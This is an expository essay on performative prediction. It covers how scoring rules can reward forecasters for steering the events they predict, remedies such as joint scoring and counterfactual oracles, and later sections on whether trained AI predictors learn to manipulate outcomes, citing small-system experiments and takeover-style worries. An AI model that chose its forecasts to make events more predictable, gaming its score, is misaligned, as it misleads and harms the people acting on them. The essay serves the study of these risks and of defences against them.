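Publishing a forecast can by itself change the probability of the event it predicts, because people may react to the forecast. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, worried depositors may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. Researchers call such a forecast a performative prediction. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and others, though the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in the 1940s.

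Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail. If she forecasts 0%, the true chance is 20%. Each percentage point she adds frightens more depositors and raises the true chance by half a point, so a forecast of *p* makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 10% makes it 25%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 60%. Only a forecast of 40%, the fixed point, is still correct after depositors react to it.

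If the newspaper pays her by the Brier score, her expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.5*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.5*p*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.1*p*

The loss rises with *p*, so she minimizes it by reporting 0%, even though the bank then has a 20% chance of failing. The next table splits the loss into the part due to the event's own uncertainty and the part due to her error.

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from error | Total expected loss |
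|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 40% (the fixed point) | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If the newspaper pays her $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, she expects to earn $76 from the honest forecast and $80 from the false one. By saying 0%, she loses $4 because the forecast is wrong but gains $8 because what happens to the bank becomes easier to predict. The payment therefore rewards her for both misreporting and influencing the event.

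Her false forecast halves the chance of failure, but depositors who believed it have left their savings in a bank that still has a one in five chance of failing. The score also gives her no reason to care whether the bank survives. If a weaker bank's chance of failing is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, the fixed point is 60% and her expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1*p*. Her best report is therefore 100%, which raises the true chance of failure from 60% to 80%.

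### Why a different proper score doesn't solve the problem

Suppose the forecaster in the first example lowers her report from the honest 40% to 39%. The true chance falls by half a point, to 39.5%. The outcome is then more certain, which is worth about 10 cents to her. Her forecast is also half a point too low, which costs her a quarter of a cent. As with the forecaster whose clients liked bold calls, a small enough misreport always gains her more than it costs.

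Other strictly proper scores have the same problem as the Brier score. Chan proves that when the true chance drifts towards the forecast, as it does here, none of them makes the honest report the best one unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, reach a similar conclusion for a much wider range of reactions. If the public's reaction is drawn at random from a smooth enough range of possibilities, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, setting aside forecasts of 0% or 100%.

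### Choosing between several fixed points

Some events have more than one self-consistent forecast. In a version of the bank example by Oesterheld and colleagues, the true chance of a bank run is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts would prove correct if the newspaper published it. Depositors stay calm if they read 10%, and they panic if they read 90%.

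A forecaster whose probability is correct loses only *p*(1 − *p*) on average, the part of the loss due to uncertainty. This is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. She would therefore avoid forecasting 60%, but she would score equally well with 10%, where the bank will probably survive, and 90%, where it will probably fail. If the lower forecast were 15% instead of 10%, her loss there would be about 0.13, so she would choose the 90% forecast and set off a panic.

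The forecaster has the same preference under every strictly proper score. Because an honest forecaster's expected score is convex in her belief, a fixed point between two others is never the best of the three. Her best report also need not be a fixed point. In this example it is 100%, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and reduces her expected loss to 0.054.

### How wrong the best report can be

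Oesterheld and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the error. This limit depends on the forecaster's influence, which is the most the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error is at most this influence multiplied by the distance between her report and 50%. In the first bank example, the influence is 0.5 and her report of 0% is 50 points from 50%, so the limit is 25 points. The actual error is 20 points. If depositors had reacted a fifth as strongly, the error could not have exceeded five points.

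Other scores have different limits. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens. Under that score, her best report is about 18%, which makes the true chance about 29%.

For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as desired without knowing exactly how people will react. Oesterheld and colleagues use scores whose stakes grow exponentially with the stated probability *p*. For a constant *K* chosen by the designer, one such score equals e^(*Kp*) × (1 − *p* + 1/*K*) if the bank fails and e^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* − *p*) if it survives. If the forecaster believes the chance of failure is *q*, her expected score is e^(*Kp*) × (*q* − *p* + 1/*K*), which is highest at *p* = *q*, so the score is strictly proper. When *q* depends on her forecast as in the first bank example, her best report is 0.4 + 1/*K*.

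| Score | Best report | True chance of failure | Cost of an error at 60%, relative to the same error at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0% | 20% | the same |
| Exponential, *K* = 10 | 50% | 45% | 7 times |
| Exponential, *K* = 20 | 45% | 42.5% | 55 times |
| Exponential, *K* = 50 | 42% | 41% | 22,000 times |
| Exponential, *K* = 100 | 41% | 40.5% | 485 million times |

The last column shows why hardly anyone would want to use these scores. A payment large enough to make a forecaster careful when the chance is 40% becomes absurdly large when the chance is 60%, and scaling it down until it is affordable at 60% leaves her practically no reason to be careful at 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that guarantees a very small error has this defect. The exponential score also makes her prefer some fixed points to others. In the form given here, she would choose the one with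 the highest chance of failure, so the designer would at least want to reverse the formula.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, even if the forecaster's influence is slight. Suppose the bank may fail, survive or be taken over. If there were two outcomes, she could only shift probability between them, and the exponential score would make accuracy matter more than anything she could gain by doing so. With three, she can misreport in one direction and move the true probabilities in another. For example, she might overstate the chance of a takeover and understate the chance of failure by the same amount, which could calm depositors and make survival more likely. A score would have to penalize small errors heavily in every direction, relative to what she could gain from influence, and no score can do that across the whole range of forecasts.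 When influence is small, the error the designer must accept grows at least in proportion to it.

To estimate the size of such errors, the researchers simulated events with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions. Across 948 cases, the best report under the Brier score differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the reactions were random, the figure is weak evidence of how far real depositors or voters would lead a forecaster to misreport.

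### Maximising a score and settling on a stable report

The forecaster in these examples works out how each possible report would affect the bank and picks the one with the best expected score, which researchers call the performatively optimal report. A performatively stable report is one she would not want to change if the true chance stayed where her report had put it. A report of 0% is not stable, because it makes the true chance 20% and she would then want to report 20%. A report of 40% is stable because the true chance is also 40%. Under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

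A forecaster can reach a stable forecast by repeatedly correcting the last one. Suppose the newspaper publishes a 0% chance of failure for many similar banks, and 20% of them fail. It publishes 20% for the next group, sees 30% fail, and then publishes 30%. Each correction halves the gap between the published forecast and the stable forecast of 40%, so after six corrections the forecast is 39.4%. This works because changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the failure rate by less than one point. If people reacted more strongly, the corrections could move the forecast away from a stable value.

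With three fixed points, repeated correction ends at 10% if the first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above. Both final forecasts are honest, but depositors may end up in a panic because the newspaper's first forecast happened to be above 60%, even though nobody chose the panic to get a better score.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also settle close to fixed points if each trader has only a small share of the market. A small trader can barely move the price, so she gains almost nothing from the price's effect on the event and does best by treating the event's true chance as fixed. A trader large enough to set the price would be in the same position as the newspaper's forecaster. Whether training an AI model on scores produces the forward-looking kind of forecaster or the self-correcting kind depends on how the training works.

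### Fining forecasters for false reports

Chan considers auditing forecasters and fining those who misreported. For example, a financial institution that published a false figure might have to hand over its internal documents. Large misreports would be easier to detect than small ones. In the model, the expected fine grows with the square of the gap between the report and the honest probability.

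Auditing moves the bank forecaster's report towards 40% but not all the way to it, because a tiny misreport still earns her more than it adds in fines. An expected fine of $2 for reporting 0% has no effect. If the expected fine for reporting 0% is $8, with smaller fines for smaller gaps, her best report is 30%. At $16 it is 35%, and at $80 it is 39%.

If the newspaper pays the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, she gains nothing from making the bank's fate more predictable, so any fine, however small, is enough to make 40% her best report. But she then has no reason to research the bank beyond what she needs to avoid the fine.

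Chan acknowledges that the audit depends on someone finding out what the honest probability was, which is hard when a false forecast looks as plausible as the true one. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

Chan's definition of honesty also causes difficulty when a confident forecast makes an event less certain. In Chan's second model, a forecast that a candidate will almost certainly win keeps some of the candidate's supporters at home. A scored forecaster then moves her report towards 50%, the reverse of what happens with the bank. Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the probability before anyone reacted. If that probability was 80%, publishing 80% reduces the true chance to about 69%, while publishing about 73% produces a true chance that matches the forecast. An auditor who used Chan's definition would fine the forecaster for publishing this accurate forecast.

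### Forecasting what happens under each reaction

Sometimes no published probability can be correct. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In their simplified case, the outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The true chance is therefore 100% after any forecast of 50% or less and zero after any higher forecast, so no forecast matches it. A matching forecast, called a fixed point, always exists if the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast, but here the true chance jumps.

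Their first remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction. "An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it" is correct whatever the government decides. The same approach can work for the bank. Suppose it has a 70% chance of failing if withdrawals are heavy and a 20% chance if they are light, and the chance of heavy withdrawals equals the published forecast, *p*. The bank's overall chance of failing is then 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the original formula. The forecaster can now report the 70% and 20%, which stay correct however depositors respond.

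This requires the forecast to influence the event only through the chosen reaction. If the forecast also makes other banks refuse to lend, the chance of failure under light withdrawals will depend on what the newspaper published. Boeken and colleagues prove that unless the assumed causal relationships rule out such additional influences, a correct forecast isn't guaranteed to exist.

Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, an ordinary score may not reward them, because the newspaper can check only the forecast for the reaction that occurred. The bank's fate is easier to predict when withdrawals are light, so an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.16 if they are light and 0.21 if they are heavy. If depositors stay calm when they read that the bank would survive a run, the forecaster does best by putting the chance of failure in a run at 0% instead of the honest 70%. The run doesn't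 happen, so the false forecast is never checked. Similarly, a traffic forecaster could predict a severe jam on a road where traffic is hard to forecast. Drivers would then all take a road where it is easier to forecast, and the prediction of a jam would go untested.

The second remedy is to stop penalizing the forecaster for the event's own uncertainty. In the first bank example, this would leave only the loss from error, which is 0.04 for a report of 0% and zero for the honest 40%. Every fixed point would then get the same score, so she would have no reason to steer the public towards one over another.

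The newspaper can't observe the true chance, but it can estimate the forecaster's squared error if it publishes the same forecast for several similar banks. Suppose it publishes 0% for ten banks and two of them fail. The squared gap between 0% and the 20% that failed is 0.04. The newspaper subtracts 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 9, or about 0.018, from this gap because the failure rate in a small group differs from the true chance by luck. On average, the result equals the forecaster's squared error, even if the group has only two banks.

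The newspaper can't make the correction with a single bank. The correction also requires the banks to be independent, and during a financial crisis they are not. If one panic brings down all ten, the newspaper has in effect observed one event.

### When the forecast guides a decision

Forecasts often influence events because people use them to make decisions. Suppose a regulator can arrange a merger for a bank, which would give it a 50% chance of surviving, or do nothing, which would give it a 25% chance. The regulator asks a forecaster for both probabilities, chooses the option with the higher reported chance of survival, and pays her according to the Brier score of her forecast for that option.

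If she reports honestly, the regulator arranges the merger and she expects a loss of 0.25. If she says that the merger would give the bank only a 20% chance, the regulator does nothing and her expected loss is 0.19. She expects to earn about $6 more by misreporting, which halves the bank's chance of survival. Nobody can test her false forecast because the merger never happens. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm used the same pair of probabilities in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such misreporting if the decision-maker consults one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best.

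Markets have the same weakness. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running a separate prediction market for each option and cancelling the bets on the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is only one third. If she corrects only solar's price, the company will choose wind and cancel her bet on solar. So she corrects solar's price and also claims that wind has no chance. The company invests in solar, and she collects her full reward for correcting that forecast.

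Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore honesty by choosing at random, with every option having some chance of being picked, and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability that the chosen option would be picked. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will study every topic equally if any question might be marked and the rarely marked questions count for proportionately more.

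Suppose the regulator takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. Dividing the forecaster's loss on the chosen option by the probability of choosing it makes her expected loss the sum of her losses on the two options, whichever one the regulator favours. Understating the merger's chance by 30 points now costs her $9 instead of earning her $6.

But one time in twenty, the regulator has to leave the bank without a merger after learning that this is the worse choice. The payments also become erratic, because when the 5% option comes up, the regulator multiplies the forecaster's loss by 20, to as much as $2,000 on one forecast. Making the bad option rarer increases the possible loss. Regulators may also be unable to convince anyone that they would choose a disastrous option because of a random draw, and Chen and colleagues prove that a market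 can't be strictly proper unless such a choice is possible.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid randomness by giving the forecaster a share in the result. Suppose the regulator offers her 99 contracts that each pay $1 if the bank survives, at prices of 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to 99 cents. She recommends an option and then buys as many contracts as she likes. If she recommends the merger, she will buy every contract that costs less than 50 cents, for an expected profit of $12.25. If she recommends doing nothing, she can expect only $3.00. She therefore recommends the better option, and her purchases show that she thinks it has about a 50% chance of working.

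This is close to the employee's bonus for a successful product launch, which also gave the forecaster a reason to want what the person paying her wanted. The scheme requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome. That is simple if the bank can only fail or survive, but a regulator who also cares about takeovers, job losses and the cost to taxpayers would have to value them all. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the adviser then has a strict incentive to report the recommended option's average value honestly, but not the probability of each outcome. Rewarding her for accurate probabilities too would tempt her to recommend whichever option was easiest to predict. If there are several advisers, none can be allowed to bet against the project, since that would give them a reason to recommend a bad option.

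Boeken and colleagues found a way to recover the missing probabilities in some cases. If the regulator knows the best option beats every other by at least a certain margin, it can add a payment for accuracy too small to outweigh that margin. For example, if the options' chances of success always differ by more than 10 percentage points, the regulator could pay $100 if the bank survives and up to $10 for an accurate forecast. A forecaster who recommended a worse option would then lose more than $10 on average, which is more than an easier prediction could gain them.

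### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to hire two forecasters and pay each one the difference between their scores, so that one gains what the other loses. Neither then earns anything by making the event more predictable, because that improves both scores equally.

In the first bank example, suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts. If both forecasters say 0%, they tie. If one switches to 40%, the newspaper publishes 20% and the true chance becomes 30%. Her forecast is then off by 10 points and her rival's by 30, so she wins $8. If both say 40%, neither can gain by changing her forecast.

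Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves a similar result for decisions. The regulator asks both forecasters about each option, believes the more favourable forecast for each, and takes the option that then looks best. If both forecasters falsely say that a merger would give the bank a 20% chance, either of them can report the true 50%, get the merger chosen and beat her rival by $9. If one of them exaggerates the bank's chance under a bad option to get it chosen, the other can win by reporting the true chance. In every stable outcome, the regulator takes the best option and gets a truthful forecast for it. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only those in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss can achieve this.

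The regulator doesn't have to value each outcome in advance or risk taking a terrible option. But the forecasters may still be wrong about options the regulator rejects, unless it is willing to choose at random among those it finds acceptable. The options also have to be specific. If "arrange a merger" leaves the choice of partner open, the forecasts may influence that choice, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

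Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, where models in training could improve their scores by steering the decision. Models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the option taken, but their accuracy across all options fell and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained against a rival forecast kept improving on both.

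The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them knows more, she may want the regulator to take the option that her rival understands least. Suppose both know that a merger gives the bank a 50% chance, but only the first knows that doing nothing gives it 25%, while the second sincerely believes it is 45%. The regulator averages their forecasts, which also works in theory when both know the truth. If the first forecaster is honest, the regulator arranges the merger and she wins nothing. If she claims that the merger has only a 10% chance, the averages are 30% for the merger and 35% for doing nothing. The regulator then does nothing, and she wins $4 because her rival's forecast is 20 points too high. In Hudson's simulation, slight differences between forecasts did not lead to this kind of dishonesty, but the forecasts came from two versions of the same model.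 Two rival firms could differ much more in what they know.

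## Whether training for accuracy teaches an AI to influence outcomes

The bank forecaster works out how depositors will react and picks the forecast that scores best. A language model trained on scores may never learn to do this. That depends on whether influencing the event could raise the score, whether training ever rewards a forecast for its influence, and whether the finished model would try to influence events once people use it.

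In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve a system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. Their example is a news site that judges its recommendation system by how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the system could improve its score by driving the unpredictable ones away. But a training method based only on the current click would hide this incentive, because a reader's departure affects only later clicks.

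Oesterheld and colleagues showed that proper scores can reward a forecaster for making an event more predictable, so the answer to the first question is often yes for published forecasts. The answers to the other two depend on how developers train the model.

### Training on past events and on published forecasts

Most published experiments with AI forecasters use events that are already over, as Turtel and colleagues did. Their model's training forecasts could not affect the results, which were already on record, so the model could improve its score only by predicting better.

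A developer could also publish a model's forecasts, wait for the results and use them to train the model further. The forecasts' influence on outcomes can then affect their scores, but whether training rewards that influence depends on the details. Suppose the developer publishes a different forecast for each of many banks like the one above, whose chance of failing is 0.2 + 0.5*p* after a published forecast of *p*, and trains the model to repeat the forecasts that scored best. On average, forecasts of 0% get a better Brier score than honest forecasts of 40%, so training favours the false forecast even if the model doesn't understand how depositors react.

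Now suppose the developer publishes last month's forecast for each bank, then scores eight new attempts by the model against what happened. None of the new attempts affected the bank, so training favours the one closest to the actual failure rate. If the developer repeats this every month, the forecasts move towards 40%, the honest forecast.

Developers can also reward influence when they choose between finished models. If a company trains twenty models on past events, publishes forecasts from all of them and keeps the one with the best results, it may select a model whose forecasts made events easier to predict. Hudson lists this kind of selection, including competition between companies, as one way AI predictors could come to exploit their influence. Customers make the same kind of selection when they switch to the forecasting service with the best record, and developers can't prevent that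 by changing how they train their models.

Some AI systems already help produce their own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes "self-evolving" language-model systems that affect which prompts and responses are generated and kept for later training. The paper develops statistical methods for such feedback loops, not for determining whether the systems learn to exploit them.

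### What training on the past leaves open

A model trained only on past events has never been rewarded for influencing one, but this doesn't show what it will do when people start to read its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and a developer trains three models on similar banks from the past. All three learn to forecast 20%, so their training scores are identical. They could still behave differently when a newspaper publishes their forecasts.

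| What the model does | Forecast in training | Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Looks for a forecast that will still be correct | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Looks for the forecast with the best score | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

Historical training data can't distinguish a model that takes account of its own influence from one that ignores it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that such data give a model no incentive to do either. The data contain no case in which the model's forecast changed an event, or should have changed one but didn't.

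One reason to expect the first kind of model is that it does only what its training required. In a discussion of the online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objected that people build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to future ones. On this view, there is no reason to imagine an agent inside the model trying to make its predictions come true.

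On the opposing view, the model that predicts best may be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. General reasoning about goals and consequences works on many kinds of problems, whereas a collection of simple rules may fail on an unfamiliar one. Hubinger and colleagues add that historical data probably include people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions. A model that learned to predict how markets react to a central bank's announcement might apply the same reasoning to its own predictions.

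This argument is better evidence that a model could work out its influence than that it would use it. A model can correctly predict that a forecast of 0% would calm depositors without choosing 0% for that reason. The training data neither rules out nor favours the third kind of model.

### Small systems that changed their own inputs

Krueger and colleagues tested the second question, whether training rewards influence, with two very simple tasks. In each, the system could make its future inputs easier by accepting a worse score now. The researchers wanted the system to ignore this opportunity.

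In one task, the system repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was certain to be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and removes 1 from the next. A system that did this was changing its inputs to make them easier to predict.

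The other task was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the system played against its own previous choice. Defecting always raised the current round's reward by half a point but lowered the next round's by a full point. A system that always cooperated would average zero, and one that always defected would lose half a point per round. The researchers set the learning method to count only the current reward, so the system was supposed to defect.

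With standard training methods, the systems almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes the settings that control learning. Systems trained this way often gave up some of their current score to get easier inputs, especially when there were many copies and the intervals were short. The scoring method had not changed, but a copy that had happened to make its own later inputs easier scored higher at the next comparison, so the training method duplicated it.

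Another method, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice from the rewards that have followed it, failed without any competition between copies. In three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the system continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time. A system that usually repeats its last choice mostly earns zero when it cooperates and loses half a point when it defects. Its estimates therefore rate cooperation at least as highly as defection, even though defecting would earn more in any single round. So a developer can't be sure of hiding an incentive just by setting a system to maximize only its current score.

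As a remedy, the researchers propose context swapping, which moves the systems between several copies of the task. If one system makes the next round easier, another system gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the comparison. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with standard training, although the systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and comparisons were very frequent.

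The remedy did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site, in which showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and their use of the site rose or fell with how much the article interested them. Population-based training improved the accuracy of the site's predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The additional change appeared only among systems more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not take advantage of it.

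These were early experiments on tiny systems. The news recommender was a one-layer neural network, and a single number determined how the system behaved in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also built an easy way to influence outcomes into each task. Learning from the slow, noisy effects of real forecasts might be much harder for a language model, or it might be unnecessary because the model can already reason about readers.

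Later research has mostly studied related problems. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes research on algorithms for training models that work well on the data those models bring about. One of its examples is a credit-scoring model that leads customers to change their finances to get a better score. In this research, a model that performs well partly because it changed its data may count as a success, whereas Krueger and colleagues were looking for ways to prevent this.

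Hudson's simulation of a decision-maker comes closer to testing the remedies. After models had learned to steer decisions, Hudson stopped rewarding them for it, which is similar to training them only on historical data. This reduced the steering, but scoring two different forecasts from the same model against each other reduced it faster and further. The models were also small networks, and their original training had explicitly calculated how each forecast would change the decision.

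### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to keep training an AI on new events without rewarding its influence. An oracle, in this sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether people will see it. They see most answers.
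3. If people are going to see the answer, the operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero.
4. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. If the operators hide 1% of answers, its expected reward is 1% of its expected score in the hidden cases. Multiplying every score by 1% doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the oracle still does best by reporting what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing how each part of the system affects the others. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

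Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the method with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, a published prediction of 6 raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published predictions remained too low.

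This error is the method's main drawback. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people usually want to know what will happen after they read it. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct after publication, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the scoring did not reward that prediction. In the bank example, the oracle would predict 20%, but the true chance after publication would be 30%.

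A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it may be especially useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an AI to identify future risks want to act on its predictions and stop them from coming true. The paper proposes a variant of this method in which the answer is hidden only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so the operators don't have to hide any real answers.

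Armstrong and O'Rourke's version has other practical problems. If 1% of answers stay hidden, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. An automatic system has to be able to check each result, and the oracle must not be able to tamper with it. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, someone still has to give the treatment for the oracle to be scored.

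The operators also can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be rewarded for predicting what happens after people read the second answer. Its forecast would no longer describe a world without AI influence. If many companies used such oracles and hid answers at different times, they would have to coordinate to avoid this problem.

The method also leaves the third question partly open, because Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle tries to maximise its reward. If it does, removing the reward for influence is enough. But training may not produce a model with exactly that aim, and a model with a different aim could still try to influence readers when they see its answer.

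### Predictors that forecast a world containing themselves

Hubinger and colleagues consider what could happen if a powerful predictor took its own influence into account. In one example, investors ask a model to predict a share price a year from now and trade on its answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell, which lowers the price.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that chose forecasts for their accuracy would push events towards whatever is easiest to predict, which need not be good for people. Their most extreme example is that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They argue that it is plausible that models would try to maximise accuracy in this way, and that it would be dangerous, but they don't assume that models generally will.

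Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why it may not be enough for people to refuse to act on forecasts that would lead to terrible outcomes. The model would then have an incentive to find predictable futures that look good but aren't, and people are poor judges of complicated plans far into the future. Individuals may also have good reason to act on a forecast that hurts them collectively. For example, every shareholder would prefer the price to rise, but each is better off selling if the others are going to sell.

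The danger depends on how much influence the model has. One model's forecast of a share price may have little effect among thousands of others, but the danger is greater if governments or large investors all rely on the same predictor.

Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that several remedies would work. Operators could ask the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its answer. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as another AI taking control. Deciding at random whether to ignore the answer would make the situation less strange. Even then, other AI systems might predict what the model would have said, and people could act on those predictions.

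Operators could instead ask the model only about past events, which its forecast can't change. This works only if the model treats those events as already over. The model might also use its own existence as evidence of what happened and predict only pasts that led to its creation.

The most direct solution would be a model that chooses its predictions without considering their effects, which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls "consequence-blind". Such a model treats the rest of the world as fixed, which leaves only one correct forecast. But a forecast can have effects through its readers, through other AI systems or by changing which questions people ask next. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would reliably make a model blind to all of these effects.

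### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has proposed building powerful AI that only predicts and explains. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI. It would learn from a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the real world during training. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, so it could not carry out a plan over many answers. Operators could also ask it what would happen if its output had no effect, and have a second copy check whether releasing an answer might cause harm.

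The researchers acknowledge that agency might still emerge, for example if the AI tried to maximise its long-term accuracy or could choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts. If operators asked about a situation that the AI considered impossible, its training would not determine a single correct answer, so a hidden goal could affect its answer. Asking the AI to write plans could also bring back some of the risks of an agent.

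Part of their reply to the worry about hidden goals is that simpler explanations start with a higher probability. Each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves that probability, so an explanation with ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal starts out 1,024 times less likely. This argument applies to the explanations the AI considers, but it is weaker when applied to the neural network that does the calculations, which only approximates the ideal reasoning.

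Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the plan further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Training rewards the predictor for getting closer to the probabilities that the data support, but never for what happens after someone uses a prediction. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing their results in use. This restriction would rule out the kind of selection that changed behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as facts for the predictor to explain.

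The predictor could still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. In the version of the bank example with three fixed points, it could report that publishing any of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that number correct. A separate program would then choose between them using rules that people had written and checked. People would still be influencing the bank's future, but openly, and they could choose the forecast that leaves the bank most likely to survive.

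Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They estimate what share of the predictors that fit the training objective about equally well would be dangerous, then multiply the largest such share by the largest factor by which training could increase it. For example, if at most one in a million predictors were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times more common, the chance would be no more than one in 10,000.

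How reassuring the formula is depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because causing a major disaster would require many coordinated errors, and that training wouldn't increase the share much because training never rewards harmful effects. But a goal-directed process inside the model might be the single cause of all those errors. The researchers respond that the errors would still make the model fit its training objective worse, but they concede that they can't fully rule out hidden beliefs that the model never puts into words.

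The guarantee also wouldn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or groups of predictors that affect each other, and anyone could still build an agent that uses the predictor to pursue a goal. The plan requires software that separates facts from mere claims in the training data, and the paper specifies what this software must do but doesn't provide a finished version. Today's leading language models are not trained this way, since developers commonly reward them for answers that human judges like.

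### The missing tests on language models

Searches of research published since June 2025 found no direct test of whether language-model forecasters learn to influence the events they predict, though the searches were not exhaustive. Without such a test, the case for concern rests on mathematics, experiments with small systems and arguments about how models generalise.

A simple test would be to give a model the same question twice, once saying that its forecast would stay sealed and once saying that a newspaper would publish it. In the bank example, a model that ignored its influence would forecast 20% both times. If the forecast was going to be published, a model that chose the forecast that would be correct after publication would move to 40%, and a model that chose its forecast to improve its score would move to 0%. A different forecast in the published case is therefore not enough to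 show manipulation, because an honest forecaster should change its answer too.

Researchers could test whether training caused the behaviour by training two copies of a model on simulated banks. Simulated depositors would react to the first copy's forecasts. The second copy would train on a record of the same questions and outcomes, which its forecasts could not affect. If only the first copy learned to forecast 0%, the reward for influence would be the likely cause. If both did, the behaviour would have come from the original model or from how it generalised.

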